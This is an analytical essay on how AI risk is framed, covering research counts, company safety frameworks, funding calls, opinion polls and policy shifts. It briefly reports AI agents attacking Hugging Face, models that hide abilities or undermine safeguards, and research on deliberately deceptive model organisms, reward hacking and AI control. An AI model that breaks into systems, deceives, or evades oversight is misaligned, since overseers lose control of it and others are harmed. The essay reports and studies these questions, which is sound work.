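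Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, searched several of the same conferences for keywords and put AI safety at about 12% of all papers in 2025, nearly twice Silva's figure. Discrimination and hate speech was one of the two biggest safety topics, along with false or unreliable information. Malicious use came third and violent, sexual or illegal content fourth, both with far fewer papers.

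The disagreement is mostly about definitions. Silva defined safety research as work on misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophic risk in highly capable systems, and ethics research as work on harms such as discrimination. Silva allowed each paper only one main subject, so a paper about a hiring program that discriminates by race would normally count as ethics. Chalkidis and Søgaard started from the MIT repository's seven domains, one of which is discrimination, so they would count the same paper as safety.

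Silva openly treats the definitions as a design choice. They would have put most research on race in another column anyway, so the low number of safety papers about race is weak evidence that the safety framing discouraged such research. Silva's separate count of papers that focused on race, whatever their field, is more informative. Of these 254 papers, only three described racial harm in the vocabulary of safety. More than half of the 254 appeared at three ethics conferences, which published 2.5% of all the papers. Researchers were doing this work, but someone who follows only the big machine-learning conferences would have missed most of it.

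Defining AI safety broadly doesn't guarantee that anyone will study a particular harm. Chalkidis and Søgaard looked for work on how chatbots affect people's minds, which would belong in a broad field. They found ten papers among about 18,000 from 2025. None was about deskilling, the loss of abilities from leaving tasks to AI, and only two were about addiction. Psychologists may publish such research elsewhere, but people who build AI systems are less likely to read it there.

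Neither study fully compares misalignment with other risks. Silva put misalignment and misuse in the same class, and Chalkidis and Søgaard left misalignment out of the areas they counted.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) gives more detail on what each community studies. They expanded their earlier review from 383 papers to 1,780 safety papers and compared these with 1,770 papers from two ethics conferences. One author read each paper's title and abstract and assigned it up to three specific risks.

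Only the ethics papers contained much discussion of software that manages employees, data that companies collect without consent, or automated decisions that people can't appeal. The safety papers were almost the only ones to discuss AI agents that collude, systems that improve themselves, and models whose written reasoning doesn't reflect how they reached an answer. Both groups studied unreliable benchmarks, systems nobody can explain, and weak governance. Malicious use was mainly a safety topic but has become more common in ethics papers since 2024.

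The selection of papers may exaggerate the contrast. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh took the ethics papers from conferences, but many of the safety papers came from organisations such as Anthropic and MIRI, because AI safety had no peer-reviewed conference of its own. In their data, the wording of safety papers also moved closer to that of ethics papers over time. Researchers may be taking up each other's problems without agreeing on a name, or, as Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn, more of them may be using AI to polish their prose.

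### What companies choose to publish

Companies employ many people who work on AI safety, so their choices greatly affect the field. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) sorts 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. It covers only technical work on large-scale misuse and accidents, so it mostly leaves out research on bias.

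Of the 80 papers, 31 were about making better use of human feedback in training, 19 were about interpretability, ten were about robustness and nine were about safety evaluations. Three examined whether AI systems seek power. One was about "model organisms", small models that researchers deliberately make deceptive or otherwise misaligned in order to study them. None was about risks from several AI systems interacting, the category closest to structural risk, and none was about controlling a system that might be misaligned.

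Commercial incentives could explain this gap just as well as a narrow definition of safety centred on alignment could. Training with human feedback also improves companies' products, as OpenAI found with GPT-3, and Delaney and colleagues note that it makes chatbots less likely to embarrass their makers. Research on interactions between different companies' agents offers less commercial reward.

Delaney and colleagues predicted that model organisms would be among the neglected areas that remained neglected, because they did not expect companies to gain much more reason to study them. Yet in 2025 both OpenAI and Anthropic published experiments on emergent misalignment. These two papers suggest that companies sometimes follow an interesting scientific result even without an obvious commercial reason, though they don't refute the forecast.

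In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) looked at a wider range of harms. They identified 1,178 papers on safety and reliability among 9,439 generative AI papers that five companies and six American universities published between January 2020 and March 2025. The companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release. Most of the research on bias came from the universities.

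After adjusting for how many of each paper's authors worked at each institution, Strauss and colleagues found that the universities had published a little over twice as many papers on generative AI as the companies. But the universities had published more than six times as many on misinformation, 53 compared with 8. Neither group had published anything on addiction to chatbots or relationships with them.

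Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives and an ideology of existential risk for these gaps, but their figures don't separate the effects of the two. In their study, "alignment" includes the ordinary training that makes a chatbot follow instructions, while "behavioural risk" includes sycophancy and reward hacking, which many researchers consider forms of misalignment.

Profit alone doesn't seem to explain why so little research addresses problems such as misinformation, medical and financial uses, and persuasion. Work on these problems made up 4% of the companies' papers and only 6% of the universities'. A simpler obstacle may be access to data. Companies can see how people use their products, while an academic studying whether a chatbot makes lonely teenagers lonelier has to recruit participants. Strauss and colleagues recommend that companies give outside researchers access to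 records of how deployed systems behave. If limited access is the obstacle, renaming the field would do little to remove it.

Effort is uneven within research on misalignment too. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025) matches research agendas to a list of core problems. It lists 29 agendas on goals that stop working as intended in new situations and 26 on superintelligent systems that could fool their supervisors, but only six on keeping systems willing to accept correction and three on the danger that somebody else releases an unsafe superintelligence first. These numbers don't measure effort very well, though, because an agenda might occupy one person or a whole department.

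### Staff and money

Figures for people and funding are even less helpful. EA Crux Project's *Field Building Analysis*, an online summary of other people's estimates, puts the field at the equivalent of 1,100 full-time staff in 2025, 600 of them in technical work, and philanthropic funding at $110 million to $130 million in 2024. It doesn't divide either figure between misalignment, misuse, structural risk and social harm.

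Research funding would be difficult to divide by danger. A grant for interpretability might help researchers find a misaligned goal, a secretly planted loyalty, or the cause of a racist answer. Someone would have to assign the money to one danger or split it by guesswork. Figures for philanthropy also leave out what AI companies spend on their own safety teams. People in AI ethics and AI safety are therefore arguing over which field gets too much money without the accounts that could settle the question.

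### How a category acquires a budget

A list of risks is most likely to affect spending when a company attaches obligations to it. Several AI companies have published frameworks that describe what they will do as their models become more dangerous. For each danger it names, a company describes a threshold, the level of ability at which a model would need stronger protection. It then needs people to design and run tests of how close each new model is to that threshold. If a model gets close, the company has to pay for safeguards or delay the release.

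In May 2025, Anthropic could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, had crossed a threshold for helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The threshold led Anthropic to release the model with tighter security against theft and extra filters to block dangerous answers, even though nobody had established that the model had crossed it.

The frameworks that three leading companies published in 2025 attached thresholds to similar dangers but treated misalignment differently.

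| Framework | Dangers with thresholds | How it dealt with misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons; cyber attacks; AI that improves itself | Studied models that hide their abilities or undermine safeguards, without setting thresholds |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, May 2025 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; AI that automates AI research | Required an argument that misaligned goals were under control once AI could automate enough research |
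| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, September 2025 | The same four kinds of weapon; cyber attacks; harmful manipulation; AI that speeds up AI research | Set levels for the kind of reasoning that could let a model undermine human control |

Companies revise these documents often, and Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. But the 2025 versions show why some dangers get thresholds more easily than others. OpenAI required a danger to be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do without AI, and either sudden or impossible to reverse. It defined "severe" as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

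Few social harms would meet those conditions. A biased hiring tool can ruin someone's prospects without killing anyone, and employers discriminated long before they had AI. Gradual disempowerment could be severe and irreversible, but it is hard to imagine how a company could test a single model before release to find out how much that model would contribute to it.

All three companies could measure a model's abilities much better than its aims, so they based their thresholds on abilities. A model that could automate AI research would be useful to a reckless company, and it would be dangerous if it had aims of its own. The same test would cover both risks. The frameworks therefore don't clearly put misalignment first, even though they favour the kinds of catastrophe that worry people who put it first.

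Silva argues that such frameworks determine which tests people build, and that those tests affect which research can get funded and published. Most of the frameworks have no threshold for racial discrimination, but NVIDIA's and Cohere's are exceptions. NVIDIA's covers "unlawful discrimination at scale" and sends serious cases to an independent ethics committee, while Cohere's covers discriminatory results in ordinary use.

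The first half of Silva's argument is convincing, because a company that has promised to measure something needs a way to measure it. The second half is a reasonable guess that Silva doesn't test. It is also easy to underestimate how much happens without a threshold. Chalkidis and Søgaard searched the technical documents of seven series of AI models from 2022 to 2025 and found that discrimination and hate speech had been a main concern from the beginning. Weapons and cyber attacks received more attention only in the last two years.

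Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest several reasons for the companies' priorities. Companies risk fines under laws against discrimination, and customers don't want an offensive chatbot. Offensive text is also easier to identify than a slow loss of concentration. They admit that these reasons are largely their own impression. Still, the history of work on hate speech shows that laws and customers can lead companies to test for a danger and guard against it without a safety framework. A framework's threshold adds a reason to hold back a model that is otherwise ready to sell.

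### Two calls from one institute

Funding calls show more directly which research a framing includes. The British government's AI Security Institute, which was called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, has run one call on the effects of AI on society and another on alignment.

In October 2024 the UK's AI Safety Institute invited proposals on "systemic AI safety", which Delaney and colleagues describe as reducing risk through the contexts in which AI systems operate. The first round offered £4 million, in grants of up to £200,000. Applicants could propose ways to protect the public from deepfakes, misinformation and cyber attacks, or to stop AI failures from disrupting finance or healthcare. A project on how to train a model with better goals would have been a poor fit.

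The institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with partners that included Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business. The fund had £15 million and offered up to £1 million per project. The money was for research on how to stop advanced AI systems from acting dangerously, either by giving them better aims or by controlling them when their aims are bad. A hospital that wanted to study how its nurses would cope with a faulty diagnostic program would have had little reason to apply.

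The alignment call had a narrower aim, but it still invited ideas from economists, cognitive scientists and cryptographers as well as machine-learning researchers. That weakens one argument for a broad field, that researchers from other disciplines will stay away from a narrow one. A clear problem and a large grant may attract an economist more than a broad definition that leaves her unsure what she could contribute.

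The difference in money doesn't show that the word "alignment" attracts more funding than "systemic safety". The calls came nine months apart and had different partners, and the earlier one was only a first round. The same work could also fit both calls. A team that studies how trading agents influence one another could write about stable markets for one call and conflicting goals for the other, so the framing would change how the team introduces its proposal more than the research itself.

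### Did the funders' beliefs come first?

Funders' beliefs may affect which research gets done more than the wording of a funding call or framework does. A funder who thinks misaligned AI could kill everyone will probably describe the field in those terms and also fund alignment research. The framing and the spending would then be correlated even if neither caused the other.

Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, give considerable support to this explanation. They trace the field's early ideas to MIRI and to Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which treated aligning superintelligence with human values as a very hard technical problem. Open Philanthropy, a large American foundation, began a programme on AI risk in 2016 and had given $330 million by 2023. The money paid for courses, conferences, fellowships and new organisations, many of which shared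 the foundation's outlook.

The field's direction also changed when its funders' beliefs did. Campos and Schiff say that the people who became influential around 2015 were less pessimistic than MIRI. They expected AI to improve gradually, so they thought researchers could learn from experiments on existing systems, and more of the money went to such experiments, which they still called AI safety. After ChatGPT made AI a political subject, Open Philanthropy quickly increased its grants for policy and governance, again without needing a new definition of the field.

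Events can also change a classification. Casper and Mindermann report that the 2026 Singapore Consensus made societal resilience a fourth main area of research because incidents of misuse and malfunction were growing and prevention alone was not enough.

Framing can still have an effect of its own. Open Philanthropy's staff can fund whatever they believe in, but the people who act on their decisions may never have thought about why the categories are there. An engineer at an AI company tests for the dangers listed in the company's framework, and a student applies for the grants that exist. Categories can therefore lead many people to act on the beliefs of a few without sharing them, even after those few have changed their minds.

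Campos and Schiff describe a dispute that shows how hard such effects are to measure. Open Philanthropy once gave OpenAI $30 million. Critics say the grant helped speed up dangerous technology, while defenders say that OpenAI would soon have found the money elsewhere and that the grant gave Open Philanthropy some influence over OpenAI's approach to safety. Anyone who claims that a framing changed research faces the same question about what would have happened otherwise. If one call for proposals excludes a project on bias, another funder might pay for it, or the team might turn to something else.

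Changes at OpenAI and Google DeepMind make a better test possible. In April 2025 OpenAI stopped setting thresholds for persuasion, and five months later Google DeepMind began setting them for harmful manipulation. Someone could count each company's tests, papers and staff on the subject before and after its change, and compare them with its other safety work. Strauss and colleagues' data can't be used for this because they end in March 2025, a month before OpenAI's change. Even with later data, a decline in this research at OpenAI might not be a result of the change, because its researchers may have already lost interest in the subject.

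## How does the framing affect public opinion and policy?

A common objection to the misalignment-centred framing is that warnings about human extinction distract people from the harm AI is already doing. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* asked people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, an essay on how the public debates risk, quotes and answers the editorial. Researchers can test the objection, since it is a claim about what people will think after they hear such a warning.

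### A test of the distraction argument

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, report three online experiments with 10,800 people. Study 1 recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, Study 2 recruited 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and Study 3 recruited 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about present harms or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' headlines would differ in topic but not in tone.

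Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of harm. In Studies 2 and 3 they also rated how likely the harm was within ten years and how large its impact would be. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses. With that many tests, a few will seem to show real effects by chance, so they also calculated the results under a stricter standard that accounts for this.

| Belief | Study and scale | Change after reading extinction headlines | Significant after the stricter calculation? |
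|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause a catastrophe | Study 1, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Yes |
| AI can cause a catastrophe | Study 3, 1 to 5 | +0.25 | Yes |
| AI can cause a catastrophe | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.31 | No |
| AI can cause immediate harm | Study 1, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| AI can cause immediate harm | Study 3, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | No |
| Immediate harm would have a large impact | Study 2, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | Narrowly not |
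| Immediate harm would have a large impact | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | No |
| Immediate harm is likely | Study 2, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | No |
| Immediate harm is likely | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | No |

The headlines slightly increased people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale, or 7% of its range. The best evidence for distraction is the fall of 0.42 in Study 2, but the larger Study 3 did not reproduce it. Even after reading about extinction, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than a catastrophe, and that immediate harm was more likely.

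The experiments measured the effect of five headlines, which may differ from the effect of years of news coverage. Participants also rated each risk separately, so they could worry more about one without worrying less about another. Ministers' time and research budgets are limited, so giving more to one risk can leave less for others. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people attribute human qualities to AI, concludes that the result is evidence against individuals being distracted but leaves open what happens to funding and regulators' attention. Hoes was similarly cautious, telling the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of attention to present ones.

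An online commentary, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, goes further and treats the result as an example of a general rule. *Study Report*, by Travis M. for the website Clearer Thinking, gives the rule some support. In October 2025, 403 Americans rated 16 possible concerns about AI. Every pair of concerns was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.48, so people who worried about job losses also tended to worry about superintelligence. Some of this correlation may arise only because certain people give high ratings to everything.

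### Which risks do people rank highest?

When asked to choose, more Americans say they are concerned about AI misuse than about misalignment. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, a national poll published on 30 September 2026, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a survey of 2,051 adults that month, most respondents worried that AI models would harm people on their own, and even more worried that people would use the models to harm others. Both polls came after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, when rogue AI was in the news.

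How people rank AI concerns depends on which concerns the pollster lists. In the Clearer Thinking study, the top three were misinformation, scams and authoritarian control, all things people do with AI, and job losses came fourth. A Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,446 adults in August 2025 listed different concerns. According to The Daily Star's *US adults fear AI could steal jobs, Reuters poll shows*, 77% feared that somebody would use AI to cause political chaos, 71% feared permanent job losses, and two-thirds feared that people would replace human relationships with AI companions. After the 2026 US midterm elections, more than seven in ten voters in Connecticut, New York and New Jersey said they were concerned about misleading AI-generated political content, according to WSHU's *Poll finds voters concerned about AI-altered political content* (December 2026).

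A forced choice can also make the less popular answer look unimportant. Only a third of Quinnipiac's respondents picked autonomous agents as the greater concern, but 73% were at least somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. The survival question, like the one in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, didn't specify a cause, though.

Most people don't sort their fears by category. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) quotes Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, whose main worry is that self-driving trucks will take jobs, including his. He also brought up *Terminator*, in which robots come back and kill everybody.

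### Which messages move people?

Campaigners need to know what will make people act, which may differ from what worries people most. In October 2025, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling. This method, called maximum difference scaling, stops people from giving every message top marks.

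Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst. Most groups ranked existential risk last or second to last, though people aged 18 to 24 put it fourth. Messages about weapons of mass destruction came in the middle and appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. But although people in focus groups cared deeply about their jobs, they rarely thought of politics as the answer, and many thought it was up to them to retrain.

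Trippenbach and colleagues argue that existential messages fail because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage most with what affects their own lives. Nuclear war is a possible counterexample, since the 1983 television film *The Day After* did influence opinion about it. They reply that Hiroshima and memories of the Second World War had already made that danger real to viewers. They admit that they have no direct experimental evidence that these tendencies explain reactions to AI.

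Each theme had only three messages, so one badly worded message can greatly lower a theme's score. That happened to mental health, where a message about AI as a good therapist lowered the average a lot. Without it, people would have picked the theme as most compelling about as often as least. The existential messages may have had a similar problem. The test also had no control group, so it shows which messages did better than others but not whether any of them would get a person to sign a petition.

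Events since then may also have made the result out of date. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in July and August 2026, in which conservative and liberal men and women turned a dial to show how they felt as they listened to a script. The July script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as a reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August Engagious replaced these warnings with an account of the Hugging Face incident, which most participants had never heard of. Many were horrified, and Engagious reports that they no longer saw talk of catastrophe as scaremongering.

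That is weaker evidence than an experiment would give. Engagious doesn't report how many people took part, and it changed other things in the script at the same time, such as adding an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction. Still, the result suggests that people dismissed loss of control because it seemed unreal, and that a single well-documented incident can change this. If they had dismissed it because they couldn't face the thought of death, a true story should have made things worse.

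The incident doesn't seem to have made Americans gloomier about AI in their own lives. Quinnipiac found that 53% expected AI to do them more harm than good day to day, about the same share as in March.

### Worrying about a risk and wanting a law

The July focus groups supported all six policies that Engagious put to them, whether or not they feared a catastrophe. Polls also show broad support for precautions against loss of control, even though it comes second when people name their greatest worry. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) surveyed 1,007 likely voters in June through opt-in online panels. Of these voters, 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems, and 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it.

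Those two figures are probably inflated, because respondents only had to agree or disagree, and it is hard to oppose an off switch when nobody mentions its drawbacks. The AI Policy Institute asked voters about federal oversight in eight other ways, and support ranged from 59% to 78%. People can also answer similar questions very differently. Quinnipiac found that 30% of Americans wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until somebody could evaluate its safety, while CBS News found very few who wanted to stop AI completely.

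The 78% supported mandatory safety and security standards, while 8% preferred no regulation. The question described standards that would prevent people from using AI to make biological weapons and prevent AI from escaping human control, so voters could support a law without choosing between misuse and misalignment. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% of Americans would require companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, a survey of 1,741 registered voters in February 2026, found that they preferred rules even if America might lose its lead. In Britain, *UK Compass* reports that people chose safety over economic opportunity in all six trade-offs it offered, but "safety" there covered far more than catastrophe, including child safety, copyright and access to health records.

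Democrats and Republicans differ more in how much AI worries them than in what they want the government to do about it. According to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious in September 2026. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 50% of employed Democrats and 32% of employed Republicans worried about losing their job or some of their hours to AI. Yet about eight in ten Americans think it highly important that the government protect workers and keep AI under human control. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that similar shares of both parties say so. A Republican who feels secure at work may still want protection for people who aren't.

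Knowing about a danger is not enough to make someone support regulation. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) found that support for legal requirements depended heavily on whether people thought the European Union's existing rules went far enough. Framing can also change which policies people want. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) showed some of their 2,142 American participants positive messages about AI's effects on the environment. These messages lowered support for regulation and raised support for subsidies. The experiment dealt with energy and climate, so its effects may not carry over to messages about misalignment.

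### From "extinction" to "opportunity"

Politicians adopted and dropped these framings without waiting for experiments. In May 2023, leading AI scientists and company heads signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement doesn't specify how AI might cause extinction, so people who feared an engineered virus could sign it alongside people who feared a misaligned superintelligence. It also doesn't call for any particular law.

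Trippenbach and colleagues consider the statement the most successful attempt so far to draw public attention to AI risk, but see little sign that it made people more interested in regulation. Web searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when newspapers reported suicides linked to chatbots. Searches are a poor guide to what governments do, though. *Big bang, low bar* points out that the White House and Downing Street were soon discussing existential risk from AI, and that the British government held its AI Safety Summit in November 2023.

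On the first day of that summit, Kamala Harris, then the American vice-president, in effect argued for the umbrella framing in a speech in London. She called for action on "the full spectrum of AI risk". Besides the woman threatened with deepfakes, her examples of present harm were an old man who loses his health cover because of a faulty algorithm and a father imprisoned because of biased facial recognition. She also took the danger to humanity as a whole seriously, but her examples were cyber attacks and biological weapons. Both are forms of misuse, so misalignment hardly featured in her broad account of AI risk.

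*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a UK House of Lords committee called apocalyptic fears about AI exaggerated and did not want them to distract policymakers from cyber attacks, child abuse material, terrorist content and disinformation. The committee added that nobody could rule out a catastrophe.

By February 2025 the American government had turned against the word "safety". Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that nobody would win the future by "hand-wringing about safety". In the same speech he promised to keep AI free of ideological bias and good for workers. Both are safety questions under the umbrella framing, so he rejected the label more thoroughly than the concerns it can cover.

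Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded the research team Google Brain, welcomed Vance's speech in his newsletter, *The Batch*, and proposed "responsible AI" as a better term. He argued that AI, like a laptop, is neither safe nor unsafe in itself because it is a general-purpose technology. Its safety depends, he said, on how people use it, and harmful uses include making deepfake pornography and giving bad medical diagnoses. He accepted that an aeroplane is different, because a badly built one can crash even with a skilled pilot.

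Ng's argument works well for misuse, but it is circular when applied to misalignment. An AI agent that may pursue aims its careful owner never gave it resembles the badly built aeroplane. Ng could answer that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face because OpenAI tested them carelessly, so the attack was an irresponsible application. But a company can only use an agent responsibly if it can roughly predict what the agent will do.

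### Two institutes drop the word "safety"

Three days after Vance's speech, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. But Peter Kyle, the minister responsible, said the institute's work would not change. The institute continued to work on misalignment under its new name, launching its Alignment Project five months later.

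In June 2025 the American government turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. The centre would still test AI systems, concentrating on what the government called demonstrable risks, such as cyber attacks and biological and chemical weapons. It would also look for hidden malicious behaviour in foreign adversaries' AI systems. By concentrating on risks that could already be demonstrated, the government favoured misuse over loss of control.

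Both governments kept their focus on the dangers a defence ministry would recognise and moved away from the social ones. This is some evidence that a broad definition of safety is politically fragile, because opponents can use its most partisan part to attack the whole field. But the new government in Washington already disliked regulation, and might have renamed its institute even if nobody there had studied bias.

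There is little evidence about whether "security" is the more popular word. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 65% of Republicans but only 56% of Democrats supported national-security testing of the most capable models. Support for a formal safety review was about equal, at 66% and 64%. National-security testing also had the lowest overall support of the eight oversight proposals. These proposals differed in substance as well as in name, so the poll can't isolate the effect of the word. To do that, pollsters could describe the same testing law to everyone but call it a safety law for some respondents, a security law for others and an alignment law for the rest.

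### "Super intelligence"

In September 2026, Dario Amodei wrote in "We Must Pace the Frontier" that AI had begun to speed up its own development across the industry. He asked for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between firms and cooperation between countries. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman and Elon Musk endorsed the idea, although the three men have very different politics. The word "pace" presents speed as the problem, so people could agree with Amodei whether they feared hostile machines, criminals or unemployment. Labow reports that 64% of Americans already thought AI was developing too quickly.

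On 29 September Donald Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, and is entirely voluntary. An auditor could look for misuse, misalignment or ordinary carelessness, so the companies could sign without agreeing on which was the main danger. But in the AI Policy Institute's poll that June, 65% of voters preferred required government review of the most capable models, while 22% preferred voluntary review.

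Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" to "AI" because he dislikes the older term, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The article credits him with coining it, but MIRI used "superintelligence" in the title of its 2014 report on alignment. The White House now uses a word for the most extreme form of AI to refer to AI in general.

The choice of term matters for an agreement between the United States and China. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the new dialogue would meet by November. The United States announced a channel for "SI incidents", while China announced one for "AI incidents". If the two terms mean the same thing, the channel covers a failure in a bank's chatbot as well as an escaped military system. If "SI" keeps its older meaning, the channel may cover nothing that has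 happened yet. The two governments could agree on a dialogue without settling this, but officials will need to know which incidents the channel covers when they decide whether to use it.

By November the American side had become a little more specific. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports a speech that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave before a planned meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. Bessent expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". That phrase comes close to describing loss of control, but it could also refer to military commanders relying too much on systems that obey them.

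The new usage also makes public opinion harder to interpret. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported in October that over half of American voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. Unless a pollster defines "superintelligent", some people will now think the question is about machines that outthink humanity, while others will think it is about ChatGPT.

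### Does talk of alignment hide politics?

Some critics object that focusing on whether machines will obey lets people avoid asking who owns them and whose jobs they take. In 2023 Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues, who had written a well-known paper on the dangers of language models, responded to the open letter calling for a pause in AI training. They said the harm comes from what people and companies do, such as exploiting workers, taking data on a massive scale and concentrating power.

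*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* makes a similar criticism on behalf of poorer countries. It argues that rich countries' fear of extinction draws more investment into the digital economy at the expense of people elsewhere, who already live with the effects of misinformation. It objects to treating existential risk as the most important risk, but doesn't dismiss it.

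Some critics say that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, and that this distracts from present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions each step of this argument. ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the worry about extinction. Even if the talk did increase hype, people wouldn't necessarily neglect present harms, and companies show strong concern about those that could damage their brands. The paper concedes that executives who resist regulation while promoting self-regulation could well distract from present harms.

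The critics are right that intent alignment doesn't settle these questions, since a payment agent that does exactly what it is told may still have put three clerks out of work. But someone can study whether the agent obeys without denying that the clerks matter. Kulveit and colleagues put the loss of human work at the centre of their account of gradual disempowerment.

There is no good evidence that the public has been misled. Nearly three-quarters of Quinnipiac's respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and the conservatives in the focus groups were unmoved by those leaders' warnings. Both sides offer mostly opinion on the separate question of what legislators and regulators have neglected because of talk about extinction. Researchers could begin to answer it by counting the hours that parliamentary committees spent on jobs, bias and extinction before and after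 the 2023 statement.

### One broad message or one specific demand?

Trippenbach and colleagues want campaigners to begin with everyday harms and build from there. They point out that air quality, biodiversity and energy security were separate causes before people grouped them as "the environment". A scandal over chatbots and suicide could likewise lead to compulsory testing before release, independent audits, liability rules and whistleblower protection, measures that would also help against catastrophes.

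They admit that this could fail. A government might answer the scandal with an age limit for chatbots and consider the matter closed. People who wanted a law against uncontrollable systems would then have helped to pass a different one. Soares makes this complaint about acquaintances who talked to politicians about terrorists first. A broader message gives politicians more ways to satisfy it with little effort.

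Breadth may also be less divisive along partisan lines than the history of the institutes suggests. In the Clearer Thinking study, overall concern about AI was unrelated to how conservative people were. Only two of the 16 concerns were noticeably linked to ideology, with more conservative people worrying slightly less about inequality and bias. The correlations were weak (−0.22 and −0.16) and the sample was small. If they hold, a broad campaign could include scams, jobs and authoritarian control without losing conservatives, and would risk losing some only over inequality and bias. Its organizers would then have to decide whether to drop those two issues, which for people in AI ethics would defeat the purpose of a broad campaign.

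A message centred on misalignment has the advantage of a definite demand, such as a halt to the development of superintelligence. But someone who expects AI to remain an ordinary technology under human control has little reason to support a halt. More modest demands require less agreement about the future of AI. A voter can want an off switch while thinking it very unlikely that anyone will have to use it. This may be why measures against loss of control poll so well even though extinction is such an ineffective slogan.

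Engagious recommends a script that combines the two approaches. It starts with jobs, children and privacy, then covers the Hugging Face incident and future catastrophes, and ends with specific measures such as a duty to report incidents. The last step matters most with conservatives, who were more willing to accept a specific measure than "more regulation". Engagious doesn't report a comparison with a script about misalignment alone, so its advice is still a plausible guess. To test it properly, researchers would randomly assign people to the broad script, the narrow one or neither, then ask them months later whether they had contacted a politician and which law they had asked for.
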